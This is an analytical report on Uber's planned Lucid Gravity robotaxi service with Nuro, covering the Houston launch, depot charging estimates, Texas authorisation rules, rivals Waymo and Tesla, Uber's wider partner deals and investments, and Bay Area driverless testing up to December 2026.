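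Nuro has worked in Houston since 2019. It began with deliveries, including groceries for the supermarket chain Kroger and later pizzas for Domino's. In 2022 it agreed with Uber to deliver Uber Eats orders in Houston and Mountain View, California. Some of its driving on Houston's public roads was at Level 4. Nuro now runs Toyota Prius test cars and Gravity robotaxis throughout the Houston area and has tested the Gravity there since December 2025, according to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026).

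Houston is a sensible second city because Nuro has had years to learn its streets and get to know its emergency services. That history also makes it a weak test of Nuro's claim that its system adapts easily to new places, though Nuro's Andrew Chapin called the city ideal for demonstrating this. A launch somewhere Nuro had never driven would be much better evidence.

Houston's reliance on freeways also does not suit the Nuro Driver. In its Texas plan for emergency services, Nuro restricts the driverless Gravity, which has a top speed of 45 mph, to surface streets. Many trips across Houston use freeways, and avoiding them can make a journey far slower. The larger of the city's two main airports, for instance, is about 20 miles north of downtown. Nuro could extend its limits before the launch, but it would need good evidence that its cars can drive at freeway speeds without an operator.

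The weather will be harder to avoid, because Nuro's cars have to stop in heavy rain and Houston gets violent thunderstorms. A mid-2027 launch would come near the start of the hurricane season. Waymo issued a recall after one of its cars drove into floodwater in Texas in April 2026, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A robotaxi service that stops for storms loses trips when many people want a ride. Uber can send a human driver instead, if one is willing to go out.

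### The depot and how many cars it could charge

Uber has signed a multiyear lease for its 50,000-square-foot depot. It plans to install 40 fast chargers and 15 maintenance bays, supplied with more than four megawatts of power, according to InsideEVs' *After San Francisco, The Lucid Gravity Robotaxi Eyes Its Next Big Market*.

Uber's human drivers supply their own cars, but Uber is investing in robotaxi depots itself. Samarth Kejriwal, who runs Uber's autonomous fleet operations, said that this investment would reduce the cost per mile, according to Axios' *Why Uber is spending big on robotaxi depots and charging infrastructure* (2026). If another company owned the depots, Uber would have to pay that company's profit margin and would have less influence over how it ran them.

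A depot's location also affects the cost. If a depot is five miles too far from the busiest pick-up areas, a car that visits once a day drives ten extra miles without a passenger, which is 5% of a 200-mile day. To choose sites, Uber maps the most popular pick-up and drop-off points and the places where drivers spend the most time on the road. Philip Henry de Frahan, Uber's head of infrastructure for autonomous vehicles, told Axios that a company could be stuck with a badly placed depot for 10 to 20 years.

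The depot's power supply gives a rough estimate of how many cars it could serve. If each car drives 200 miles a day, including trips without passengers, and takes 0.45 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from the grid per mile, it needs 90 kWh a day. The per-mile figure is fairly cautious for a large electric SUV and allows for air conditioning, Nuro's computer and sensors, and charging losses. Four megawatts for 24 hours would supply 96,000 kWh, enough for about 1,070 cars.

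A real depot could not reach that number, because cars arrive unevenly and Uber will want most of them on the road at busy times. If the chargers delivered half their maximum output on average, they could support about 530 cars. The table shows how the number of cars changes with daily mileage and charger use.

| Miles per car per day | Chargers at 30% of maximum output | At 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
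| 150 | 430 cars | 710 cars | 1,000 cars |
| 200 | 320 cars | 530 cars | 750 cars |
| 300 | 210 cars | 360 cars | 500 cars |

The depot could therefore probably charge several hundred cars. The number of chargers gives a similar estimate. Four megawatts divided among 40 chargers is 100 kilowatts each, so a car would need 54 minutes to take 90 kWh. If each car occupied a charger for an hour, including moving it and plugging it in, the depot could charge 240 cars during six quiet hours at night. A larger fleet would have to charge partly during the day, which should be manageable because the Gravity's battery can last for a full 200-mile day and the cars can wait until demand is low.

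Uber may run out of space before it runs out of power. A parked car takes up roughly 300 square feet, including room to manoeuvre, so 50,000 square feet would hold only about 170 cars, even with no repair bays or offices. To keep several hundred cars there overnight, Uber would also need a large outdoor lot or a second site.

The depot is still big for a new service. A hundred Gravity robotaxis each driving 200 miles a day would use only about 9% of its maximum output. But Uber may eventually need more than one depot. If it divided its minimum order of 35,000 cars equally among 30 markets, Houston would get nearly 1,200.

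### Can Uber build it in time?

Uber expects construction to start in early 2027, roughly three to six months before a mid-2027 launch. That is too little time to put up most new buildings of this size. It could be enough to convert an existing building, especially if Uber opens some of the chargers before the rest of the work is finished.

Connecting the electricity supply may take longer than the building work. A four-megawatt connection usually needs new transformers and switchgear, which can take many months to arrive. Uber can order them before construction begins, and presumably knows this from planning similar sites in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Dallas. If it waits until 2027 to order them, the full depot will almost certainly not be ready by the middle of that year.

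Uber has also secured a separate charging site in Houston, which it calls a pitstop. It has not published the site's size, but a small site would be enough for a small launch. Under the same assumptions as before, fifty cars would need 4,500 kWh a day. Four 100-kilowatt chargers, each running half the time, would supply 4,800 kWh a day, and eight could support about 100 cars.

Uber also needs a depot to repair and clean the cars. Nuro must already have one in Houston, since it runs test cars there day and night, and Uber might be able to use it for the first few months. A delay in opening Uber's own depot would therefore be more likely to slow the service's growth than to prevent its launch.

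### What Texas law requires

The state of Texas decides whether robotaxis can operate in Houston. The Texas Transportation Code bars cities from imposing their own rules on how automated vehicles operate, so Houston's council could not require a local permit or limit the number of robotaxis. The city's police can still enforce traffic laws against them.

Texas has allowed automated vehicles to drive without a human operator since it passed Senate Bill 2205 in 2017, according to an information packet for developers from TxDOT, the state's transport department. For most of the next nine years, developers did not need the state's permission to start a driverless service.

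Texas legislators changed the law in 2025 with Senate Bill 2807. Its main requirement is that companies get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but the state had to write detailed rules before it could enforce this requirement. Enforcement began on 28 May 2026, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

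The text of the statute published by the legal database Counsel Stack requires the authorisation only for vehicles without a human driver, so Nuro does not need it for tests with a safety operator. Uber could also open a public service in Houston without it if every car had an operator, although that would not be the driverless service the companies have promised.

The process for a driverless service, which the department sets out in TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, has four steps:

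1. The company gives the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan that explains how police, firefighters and ambulance crews should deal with its vehicles.
2. It applies to the motor vehicle department and acknowledges a list of requirements. The vehicle must be able to obey traffic laws and reach a safe state if its driving system fails. It also needs a recording device, registration, insurance and a driving system that complies with federal law.
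3. The department checks the application and must approve it if it is complete.
4. The company lists each vehicle that it will use, and reports any material change to its application within 30 days.

The authorisation is free, does not expire, and mainly establishes who is responsible for the cars. The department does not give the cars a driving test or require a minimum number of test miles, so the authorisation is weak evidence that they drive safely.

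The state has more power once the cars are on the road. The department can suspend, restrict or revoke an authorisation if a vehicle is unsafe and endangers the public, meaning it has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The department must first give the company time to correct the problem. A company that loses its authorisation can appeal to a state hearings office, and it gets the authorisation back immediately if the hearing is not held within the required 60 days.

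These rules favour companies that want to start quickly, but also leave much of the judgement about safety to them. California, by contrast, requires separate permits for supervised tests, driverless tests and commercial deployment, and a second regulator must approve any service that carries passengers.

### Does Nuro or Uber hold the authorisation?

Nuro appears to have state approval, and Uber does not. Nuro had 47 vehicles in the Texas database in late May 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and the state lets a company list vehicles only after approving its application. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also lists Nuro, but not Uber, among companies with plans for emergency services. In early December, Uber still had no entry in Platform Aeronaut's *United States*, an online tracker of robotaxi fleets.

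Nuro is also the obvious company to hold the authorisation for the public service, because most of the requirements concern the driving system. There is a precedent in Austin, where Waymo holds the authorisation for cars that passengers book through Uber. However, Waymo owns those cars, whereas Uber and its fleet partners will own the ones in Houston. The companies will therefore have to agree on whose authorisation covers the Houston cars, which should not take long because the application requires little.

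Under Nuro's plan for emergency services, an empty car that a Houston police officer wants to stop should pull over when it detects the lights and siren, lock its brakes and turn on its hazard lights. The officer can then call a hotline to reach Nuro's remote staff, and the car will not drive itself away until the officer tells them it can go. After a crash, the car will not drive itself at all, and Nuro will tow it.

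### Has the Houston date changed?

The partners have delayed the Bay Area launch to the first quarter of 2027 but have not announced a new date for Houston. If both dates hold, the two launches will now be only about three to six months apart. Engineers dealing with early problems in the Bay Area may also have to prepare the cars for Houston.

Nuro has not announced any driverless testing of the Gravity in Houston, which is a greater risk to the launch date than Texas law. The tests that began in November 2026 cover only four Bay Area cities, and the partners plan to add more cities in that region in 2027. Their current schedule there puts the public launch one to four months after the first driverless test. With the same gap, Nuro would have to start driverless tests in Houston between about March and May 2027 to be ready by the end of June.

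The Houston launch could move faster than the Bay Area one, because Nuro will have learned from the Bay Area and will not have to wait for several permits. But Nuro will need to test separately for local conditions such as heavy rain, and a serious fault in the Bay Area would probably delay both services. A mid-2027 launch is still possible, but one with a few dozen cars in a small area looks much more likely than a large one.

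### Waymo and Tesla are already there

Uber will enter a market where two other companies already offer driverless rides. Waymo invited its first Houston passengers on 24 February 2026, using dozens of Jaguar cars in an area of about 25 square miles that included downtown, Montrose and the Heights, according to Axios' *Waymo introduces autonomous rides in Houston* (2026). In May it announced an expansion to 50 square miles in time for the football World Cup, according to Axios' *Waymo nearly doubles Houston service area before World Cup* (2026). The new area included the city's main stadium and the Texas Medical Center.

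Waymo opened its Houston service to everyone on 20 August 2026, after carrying more than 100,000 people from its waiting list (Waymo, 2026). By mid-2027 it will have served the city for about 16 months, including the period before it opened to everyone. Many of the people most eager to try a robotaxi will already have Waymo's app.

Waymo has made mistakes in Houston too. In March 2026 one of its cars tried to drive the wrong way in a carpool lane, ABC13 Houston reported. Waymo also suspended freeway driving across the United States on 1 December, a week after news of a recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes, according to headlines collected by Platform Aeronaut. While the suspension lasts, Waymo will have the same disadvantage on long trips as Nuro would under its current limits.

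Tesla began carrying passengers in Houston without safety operators in April 2026. In October it expanded its service area from about 25 to 254 square miles, about five times the size of Waymo's, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *造型像火箭！特斯拉休斯顿Robotaxi服务范围扩至10倍，面积是Waymo的5倍* (2026). About 1.2 million people live in the new area, which excludes both main airports.

Tesla's map makes its service look bigger than it is. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company had only 34 cars to cover the new area. That is one car for every 7.5 square miles. Two days later, *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the map included places downtown that Tesla would not serve, according to the creator of an independent robotaxi tracker. Tesla's app had also quoted 40 minutes for a two-block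 trip.

Tesla's mileage also suggests that its Houston service is small. Its cars there had driven nearly 226,000 autonomous miles by mid-October, or roughly 1,300 miles a day since April, which six or seven busy taxis could cover.

Neither company regularly publishes the size of its Houston fleet, but the new Texas law requires them to list their vehicles in the state. The May figures in the table come from Quartz and, for Tesla, Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). The December figures come from Platform Aeronaut.

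| Company | Service in Houston | Area in Houston | Vehicles in Texas, late May 2026 | Vehicles in Texas, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Open to everyone since August | About 50 square miles | 577 | 1,259 |
| Tesla | Carrying passengers since April | 254 square miles on the map | 42 | 1,244 |
| Zoox | Supervised tests announced in September | None yet | 35 | 15 |
| Nuro, for Uber | Supervised tests | Not announced | 47 | 47 |

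These totals cover the whole state, and a company can list a car before it carries any passengers. Tesla's total is especially misleading for Houston because, by late November, 822 of its vehicles in the Texas registry were Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel. According to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, Tesla was using these only in Austin and Dallas, while Houston had the Model Y. But Tesla could quickly improve its Houston service by moving some of its cars there.

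Amazon's Zoox may become a fourth competitor. It named Houston one of its newest markets in September (WOAI, *Zoox Autonomous Vehicles are Headed to the Space City*, 2026) and planned to start with supervised tests (MATR, *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities*, 2026).

Uber's main advantage in Houston is its existing customers, who will not need to download another app. Tesla's long waits suggest that Uber should begin with an area small enough for its fleet. With 50 cars in 50 square miles, Uber would have more than seven times as many cars per square mile as Tesla had in October. Its human drivers could cover the rest of the city.

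## Uber's other self-driving partners and its separation from Waymo

Waymo competes with Uber in Houston, but in Austin and Atlanta it supplies driverless cars to Uber's passengers. That arrangement will probably end in 2028. Uber has signed up more than a dozen self-driving developers, including Nuro, so that it can manage without Waymo.

### Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta

Uber and Waymo became partners in May 2023, five years after settling their lawsuit over trade secrets. *Uber and Waymo expand driverless ride service in two new major metros* (Lung, 2024) reports that they started in Phoenix. Waymo also ran its own app there, so passengers could book its cars through either company.

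In September 2024, Uber and Waymo announced a different arrangement for Austin and Atlanta, where Uber's app would be the only one offering rides in Waymo's cars. Uber would also manage and dispatch the fleet of electric Jaguars and handle cleaning and repairs, according to The Star's *Uber, Waymo expand driverless rides to more cities* (2024).

The exclusivity also bound Uber. An Uber spokesperson said in July 2026 that ending it would let Uber bring other developers' robotaxis to the two cities. Until it ends, Uber apparently cannot offer the Gravity robotaxi in Austin, which may be another reason Houston will be the robotaxi's first Texas city.

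| City | Waymo's cars on Uber's app since | Other way to book them | End of the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2023 | Waymo's own app | Ended in May 2026 |
| Austin | March 2025 | None until January 2028 | May 2028 at the earliest |
| Atlanta | June 2025 | None until January 2028 | May 2028 at the earliest |

At first the deal suited both companies. Waymo could open in two cities without finding its own passengers, and Uber could offer the most experienced driving system in the country without buying any cars. Frank McCleary, a partner at the consultancy Arthur D. Little, told Smart Cities Dive that such partnerships also helped Waymo get riders used to driverless cars. The partnerships also helped city officials reassure residents that robotaxis would not eliminate drivers' jobs.

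### How the partnership came apart

The Atlanta service opened on 24 June 2025, days after Tesla began its own robotaxi service in Austin, according to Liedtka's (2025) *Uber and Waymo are rolling out robotaxi services in Atlanta*. Atlanta was the last city that Uber and Waymo added to their partnership. By July 2026, Waymo had launched its own app in six more cities outside San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. Uber's shares fell after almost every such launch because investors feared that Waymo would eventually take Uber's passengers.

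The Phoenix arrangement ended quietly in May 2026. Riders noticed that Waymo's cars had disappeared from Uber's app, and the companies confirmed the split on 29 June, according to *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix* (Popa, 2026). Waymo moved the cars into its own app's fleet. The cars also make deliveries for DoorDash and carry public transit passengers in a programme with Via. Uber said it was preparing a service in Phoenix with another partner, which it did not name.

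On 24 July, Uber confirmed that Waymo had given notice that it would open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. Uber's shares fell more than 4% that day and closed below $66, according to *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026). They had already been falling, and were down almost 20% for the year.

Waymo's notice ends the exclusivity, but Uber said the current fleet would stay on its app until at least May 2028, when the contract runs out. Passengers in Austin and Atlanta should therefore be able to book a Waymo through either app for about four months. In November 2026 Uber was still the only way to book one there, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026). Some headlines, such as Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), made the break sound more immediate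 than it is.

The companies could still extend the contract, but the Financial Times reported in July that Waymo was exploring ways to leave the partnership altogether. Phoenix is also a discouraging precedent for Uber. It was the only city where both companies' apps offered Waymo's cars, as they will in Austin and Atlanta from January 2028, and Waymo chose to keep offering them only through its own app.

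### What each company says is wrong

Waymo's complaint is about the service passengers get. Tekedra Mawakana, its co-chief executive, told Bloomberg in November 2026 that booking through a partner was "a little bit of a crapshoot", because a passenger might not get a Waymo. Riders who had used Waymo's app in San Francisco wanted the same experience elsewhere. Mawakana also said that a direct relationship with riders was important to Waymo, and that it had needed partners early on because it lacked scale.

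When no robotaxi is free, Uber sends a human driver, which shortens the wait but disappoints riders who wanted a driverless car. Uber and Waymo are probably both right about their own customers, since Uber's mainly want to get somewhere, whereas anyone who downloads Waymo's app has already chosen a driverless car.

Waymo also no longer lacks scale. By November it had roughly 4,000 vehicles in the United States and was providing more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 cities, or about 18 trips per vehicle per day. In Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said that robotaxis on Uber's network often make between the mid-20s and low 30s of trips per day. The two figures probably aren't comparable, so they don't show that Waymo would give up a lot of business by leaving. Waymo's total probably includes cars in testing or under repair, and the word "often" suggests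 that Khosrowshahi was describing the better results.

Uber's public complaints have been about safety. Begeek's *Waymo veut prendre ses distances avec Uber* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli, posted a video of a Waymo car's driving, which Neppalli considered dangerous and called frightening. In May, Khosrowshahi criticised how some robotaxis behave in school zones and during emergencies, without naming Waymo. In August, Khosrowshahi repeated the criticism and extended it to large power cuts, when traffic lights go dark. Another worry was a stalled car blocking a presidential motorcade in Washington.

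These complaints are based on real incidents. A Waymo car passed a stopped school bus, and robotaxis have driven into flooded streets and active crime scenes. But Uber also has a commercial reason to make the complaints. Uber and Waymo have been on opposite sides of several disputes over robotaxi rules, and Khosrowshahi argued in August that "sometimes you got to slow down" to get regulation that lasts. Slower approvals would hurt Waymo most, since it has cars ready to deploy, and would give Uber's other partners time to catch up. Nuro would face the same rules, though, so any strict standard Uber supports could later delay its own service.

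Khosrowshahi was much warmer about Waymo when an analyst asked directly about the partnership. He called Waymo a "very, very important partner", said that cooperation on the ground was still strong, and expected to keep operating in both cities in 2027. Uber did not want to depend on one supplier. That policy is reasonable, but Waymo had already given notice, which makes it seem less like a choice.

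### The other partners

Khosrowshahi expects self-driving to develop as AI language models have. Several companies now have leading language models and others give theirs away, though a few years ago many people thought one model would win. If the same happens with driving systems, developers will need passengers more than Uber needs any particular developer. As evidence, he cited three events from the week before the call: Nvidia released a driving model with open weights, the British developer Wayve received a permit in the UK, and Amazon's Zoox received approval to expand its robotaxi service.

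The table compares the main partnerships. On the August call, Uber gave only totals for its spending and vehicle orders, and "not itemised" means it gave no separate figure for that partner on the call. Planned dates also come from the call unless the table names another month.

| Partner | What it supplies | Uber's money | Promised vehicles | Cities | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid and Nuro | Car from Lucid, driving system from Nuro | $500 million committed to Lucid and nearly $500 million to Nuro | At least 35,000 | Bay Area, Houston | Driverless testing in the Bay Area; public launch planned for early 2027 |
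| Waymo | Cars and driving system | Uber does not buy the cars | Waymo owns the fleet | Austin, Atlanta | Live and driverless; contract runs to at least May 2028 |
| Rivian | Car and driving system | Not itemised | 10,000 ordered, option for 40,000 more | San Francisco, Miami | Planned for 2028 |
| Wayve | Driving system | Not itemised | Not itemised | London, Tokyo | Launches planned by the end of 2026 |
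| Baidu | Cars and driving system | Not itemised | Not itemised | London | Launch planned by the end of 2026 |
| WeRide | Cars and driving system | Not itemised | Not itemised | Abu Dhabi, Riyadh | Both cities live by November 2025 |
| Avride | Driving system | Not itemised | Not itemised | Dallas | Live |
| Nvidia | Driving system and computer | Not itemised | Not itemised | Los Angeles, San Francisco | Planned for 2027, with 28 cities by 2028 |
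| Stellantis | Cars for Nvidia's system | Not itemised | Not itemised | None named in August | Planned |
| Zoox | Car and driving system | Not itemised | Not itemised | Las Vegas | Launch planned by the end of 2026 |

Several of Uber's partners will compete with each other. Baidu and Wayve are both due in London. Nvidia, which owns shares in Nuro and supplies it, will also offer a rival driving system. Its cars are due in San Francisco, where the Gravity robotaxi will already be operating if its launch goes to plan, so Nuro will have competitors inside Uber's app as well as outside it.

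Uber's Rivian order is the closest in size to its Lucid order. The firm commitment is less than a third of the Lucid minimum, but an option would bring the Rivian total to 50,000 vehicles, according to Smart Cities Dive. Khosrowshahi was enthusiastic about Rivian because it makes both the car and the software, and uses very affordable parts.

Uber will also give all its partners driving data. Its AV Labs unit is preparing hundreds of cars with robotaxi-grade sensors to record the kinds of driving that ride-hailing involves. Developers normally collect their own examples of rare situations, so sharing them could save a lot of repeated work and help Nuro learn new cities more cheaply. But Nuro's rivals will receive the same data, and developers with less driving experience of their own have the most to gain.

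### The $10 billion plan

Uber told investors in August 2026 that it would invest more than $10 billion in autonomous vehicles over several years and had commitments for about 120,000 vehicles. Balaji Krishnamurthy, its chief financial officer, divided the spending into two kinds.

Some of the money buys shares in companies that develop driving systems, usually with milestones attached, as with Nuro. Krishnamurthy said these investments let Uber see what its partners plan to build and give it priority access to their systems when they are ready. The rest supports the physical service. It can pay for depots and fleet operations, or guarantee orders for carmakers that won't build a robotaxi without a committed buyer.

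Krishnamurthy also said that for every dollar Uber had invested, its partners had raised another $2.50 from other investors. Uber's backing probably attracts money, but the ratio doesn't measure how much. Nuro, for example, had raised $106 million of its August 2025 round before Uber's deal was announced. Some of Uber's other partners would also have found investors without its help.

The two totals are hard to reconcile. Khosrowshahi said Lucid's car could cost $70,000 to $80,000. If all 120,000 vehicles cost $70,000, the fleet would cost $8.4 billion. Adding the commitments to Lucid and Nuro brings the total to about $9.4 billion, which leaves little for depots and other partners. Lucid's midsize model and Rivian's should be cheaper, but Uber will almost certainly still need fleet partners or lenders to buy a large share of the vehicles. Krishnamurthy said Uber was already working with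 outside financial sponsors on this.

"Commitments" may also be too strong a word for all 120,000 cars. Lucid's minimum of 35,000 and Rivian's firm order of 10,000 total 45,000, or 38% of that figure. Rivian's option for another 40,000 would bring the total to 85,000, or 71%. Uber did not list the orders behind its figure, but it must include either options like this one or very large orders from other partners. Khosrowshahi said the Lucid order had "kind of guaranteed volume", although the contract contains several conditions under which Uber could end up with fewer cars.

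The plan is large but spread out. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Uber spent about $4 billion on shares in Delivery Hero, a delivery company it has agreed to acquire. Uber has not yet estimated how much the robotaxi spending will reduce its profits, but Krishnamurthy promised more detail as large deployments get closer.

### Is Uber keeping to its targets?

In November 2025, Uber expected to have autonomous vehicles in at least 10 cities by the end of 2026, according to TipRanks. At the time, Uber had services in Abu Dhabi, Atlanta, Austin and Riyadh. By August 2026, it was operating in seven cities and had raised its year-end target to 15.

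Khosrowshahi said Uber counts launches with a safety operator as well as those without, which makes the target easier to reach.

Uber needed eight more cities in less than five months. Khosrowshahi named launches in the Bay Area, Las Vegas, London, Tokyo and Zagreb. Uber's partners in Zagreb are the Chinese developer Pony and the Croatian company Verne. These launches would bring Uber to 11 or 12 cities, depending on whether Las Vegas already counts as live because of Motional's supervised service there. London counts once, even with two partners. The Bay Area launch has slipped to 2027, which reduces the total to 10 or 11.

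The other four or five cities would have to come from launches that Khosrowshahi did not name on the call. That is possible, since Uber's plans for 2026 and 2027 also included Arlington in Texas, Dubai and Munich, and a service with safety operators needs less preparation than a driverless one. The original target of 10 looks achievable, but 15 looks doubtful, especially since every named launch would also have to happen on time.

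With the third-quarter results on 4 November, Khosrowshahi said that about 700 fully autonomous vehicles should be operating on Uber's platform by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 by 2027 (presumably the end of the year), according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). These figures are a more useful measure than a list of cities. They are harder to inflate because a car with a safety operator would not normally count as fully autonomous.

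| Fleet | Vehicles | Share of the 120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's platform, expected by the end of 2026 | About 700 | 0.6% |
| Uber's platform, expected by 2027 | More than 2,000 | 1.7% |
| Waymo's US fleet, November 2026 | About 4,000 | For comparison, 3.3% |

Uber's expected fleet for 2027 is about half the size of Waymo's current fleet. It presumably includes Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, which may leave the platform a few months later. Uber would then have to replace them before its fleet could grow.

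The 2027 figure also suggests a slow start for the Gravity robotaxi. Lucid's minimum order averages about 1,667 vehicles a year, but Uber expects its whole platform, including all its partners, to add only about 1,300 vehicles or somewhat more in 2027. The first Gravity deliveries will probably be well below the average rate, because both the car and its driving system are new. It is much less likely that Uber expects very little from its other partners.

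Robotaxis will remain a tiny part of Uber's business for some time. Uber provided 4.1 billion trips, including deliveries, in the third quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), or about 45 million a day. If each of the 700 vehicles made 28 trips a day, together they would make fewer than 20,000 daily trips, or 0.04% of the total. With 2,000 vehicles, the share would be about 0.13%.

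The same results included a $476 million pre-tax loss from changes in the value of Uber's shareholdings, in a quarter when net income was $512 million. Uber's strategy of holding shares in its partners can therefore noticeably affect its profits. The loss covers all of Uber's stakes, so it does not measure how the robotaxi investments are doing.

### The $100 million for Travis Kalanick's Atoms

Uber has invested $100 million in Atoms, a company Travis Kalanick founded after leaving Uber, according to a Financial Times report described by Popa (2026) in *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski*. The newspaper's sources said Atoms was developing robotaxi technology and had held preliminary talks with Uber about operating it on Uber's network. They also said Anthony Levandowski, the engineer at the centre of Waymo's lawsuit against Uber, was leading the work.

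Atoms denied that it was entering the business, calling itself "an industrial software company" with "no plans to enter the saturated robotaxi market". But it said Uber was a partner and might use Atoms' technology for ride-hailing if that proved helpful. Uber declined to comment.

These accounts are partly compatible. A company could develop driving software for Uber's robotaxis without running a robotaxi service itself, and could then truthfully say it was not entering the market. But the denial is hard to reconcile with the claim that Atoms has discussed operating robotaxis on Uber's network, and no public evidence resolves the conflict. Until some does, it is best to treat the $100 million as a reported investment in Atoms and not to count Atoms among Uber's robotaxi partners.

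Levandowski received an 18-month prison sentence over the files taken from Google, and then a pardon from Donald Trump in 2021. In March 2026, Atoms acquired Levandowski's next company, Pronto, which automates vehicles for mining and heavy industry. The Financial Times put the cost of the Waymo litigation to Uber at close to $350 million. The settlement is usually valued at $245 million, and the higher figure perhaps includes legal fees. Uber still depends on Waymo for its driverless cars in two American cities, and investing in Levandowski's employer is unlikely to improve relations.

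### How the Lucid and Nuro programme differs

Uber has more control under its agreement with Lucid and Nuro than it had under its agreement with Waymo. Lucid builds the Gravity robotaxi only for Uber's network. Waymo could open its own app because it owned its cars and had its own passengers in other cities. Nuro has neither, so it could not leave in the same way, at least with this car.

The exclusivity covers only the Gravity robotaxi. Nuro can still license its driving system to others, and Lucid plans to supply Bolt, so a competitor could get a similar car or the same driving system, but not the combination Uber is about to launch.

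The deals also differ in who owns the cars. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber looks after Waymo's cars, and Waymo bears the loss if they stand idle. Uber and its fleet partners will own the Gravity robotaxis, so they will bear that loss but also decide where the cars go. A supplier cannot move them into its own fleet as Waymo did in Phoenix.

Uber also holds shares in both Nuro and Lucid. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, a large Uber shareholder, controls Lucid and has a representative on Uber's board. In August, Khosrowshahi cited the fund's backing as a reason to expect Lucid to deliver. The connection may well help keep Lucid in business, but it also gives Uber another reason to be patient with a supplier that is running short of money.

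Uber's deal with Rivian is the most similar, because Uber has ordered thousands of Rivian's cars as well. But Rivian supplies both the car and the driving system, so Uber cannot replace one without the other, and the Rivian service is not due until 2028. The Gravity robotaxi should reach the public at least a year earlier, and will be the first large test of whether Uber can assemble a robotaxi service from separate suppliers. If the launch dates hold, Uber will have several months of results from the Bay Area and Houston before Waymo opens its own app in Austin and Atlanta.

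## Tests and permits up to December 2026

Before Uber can open the service, Nuro has to show that the Gravity robotaxi can drive without a safety operator, and two California regulators have to approve it. By early December 2026, some of the cars were driving in four cities with nobody at the wheel. Nuro had not said that those cars were carrying passengers, and it still lacked permission to charge for driverless rides.

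### From manual driving to an empty driver's seat

The first autonomous road tests, with a safety operator on board, took place in December 2025, according to a Nuro statement of 8 May 2026. PhocusWire (2026) gave the same month in its report from the CES technology show. Kothari, in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*, gives January, when the companies announced the tests. Accounts of when testing began differ mainly because some count the manual driving that followed the first deliveries in September 2025, which Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) described.

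Uber employees began ordering supervised rides in the week of 6 April 2026, according to Electrek (2026). That month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Nuro permission to test the Gravity without an operator. Faisal dates this permit to May, probably because the news came out then. The permit is on the DMV's public list but has no issue date there, so Nuro's statement is the best evidence for April.

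Nuro did not announce any driverless tests until 24 November, about seven months later. The four cities it chose, Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, are all in Santa Clara County. Nuro has its headquarters in Mountain View, and a DMV list from March 2025 (California DMV (2025)) shows that it already had permission to test its delivery robots without an operator in all four cities. Starting in familiar cities makes sense, but good results there will be weaker evidence of how the car would manage in an unfamiliar one.

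Some coverage made the tests sound more advanced than they were. The headline of *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026) placed them in San Francisco, which is outside both the test area and the area covered by Nuro's permit. The headline also referred to "rides", although Uber's employees had not yet taken a trip without an operator.

Those employee trips will test how passengers respond when a car stops unexpectedly and there is no driver to ask. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) describes an image released by Lucid in which the cabin screen shows a planned right turn and indicates that the car is waiting for pedestrians. Passengers can also contact support or ask the car to pull over. Nuro and Uber need to learn whether people understand the screen, and whether they ask to get out in places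 where the car can't safely stop.

### How many cars run without an operator?

The companies have not published how many cars run with nobody at the wheel. Kothari wrote that more than 100 Gravity SUVs "are included in these driverless tests", but it is very unlikely that all of them now run that way. Lucid had delivered a little over 100 cars for the whole programme, and the ones in Houston still have safety operators, as GeekRadar noted.

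The figure of 100 is almost certainly the size of the entire test fleet. The Next Web reported 100 engineering cars in April, and Nuro reported "nearly 100" in May, when every car on public roads had an operator. Nuro may well have started with only a few cars, which would be the cautious approach.

### Why did the Bay Area launch move to 2027?

In July 2025 the companies planned to launch a robotaxi service in a large American city in late 2026. They still planned to launch in 2026 when they chose the Bay Area, and in June 2026 S&P Global's *Uber, Nuro, Lucid plan Houston robo-taxi rollout by 2027* still gave the Bay Area launch as "later in 2026". On 24 November they postponed it to the first quarter of 2027 without giving a reason.

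The driverless testing permit can't have caused the delay, since Nuro had it for months before using it. The timing of production at Lucid's factory is a more plausible cause. In late November, Lucid expected to start building the first cars for the public service within weeks, according to AiSeek. That roughly matches the late 2026 target in the production contract, so the factory does not seem to have fallen far behind, but the original plan left almost no time between building the cars and opening the service to the public.

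The late start of driverless testing is probably the main cause of the delay. A company that first runs a car on the road without an operator in late November can't responsibly open to the public in December, even with enough cars and every permit. Nuro may have found problems during the supervised tests, or it may have needed more time to collect evidence. The short delay suggests that the companies don't expect to redesign anything major.

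### California's two regulators

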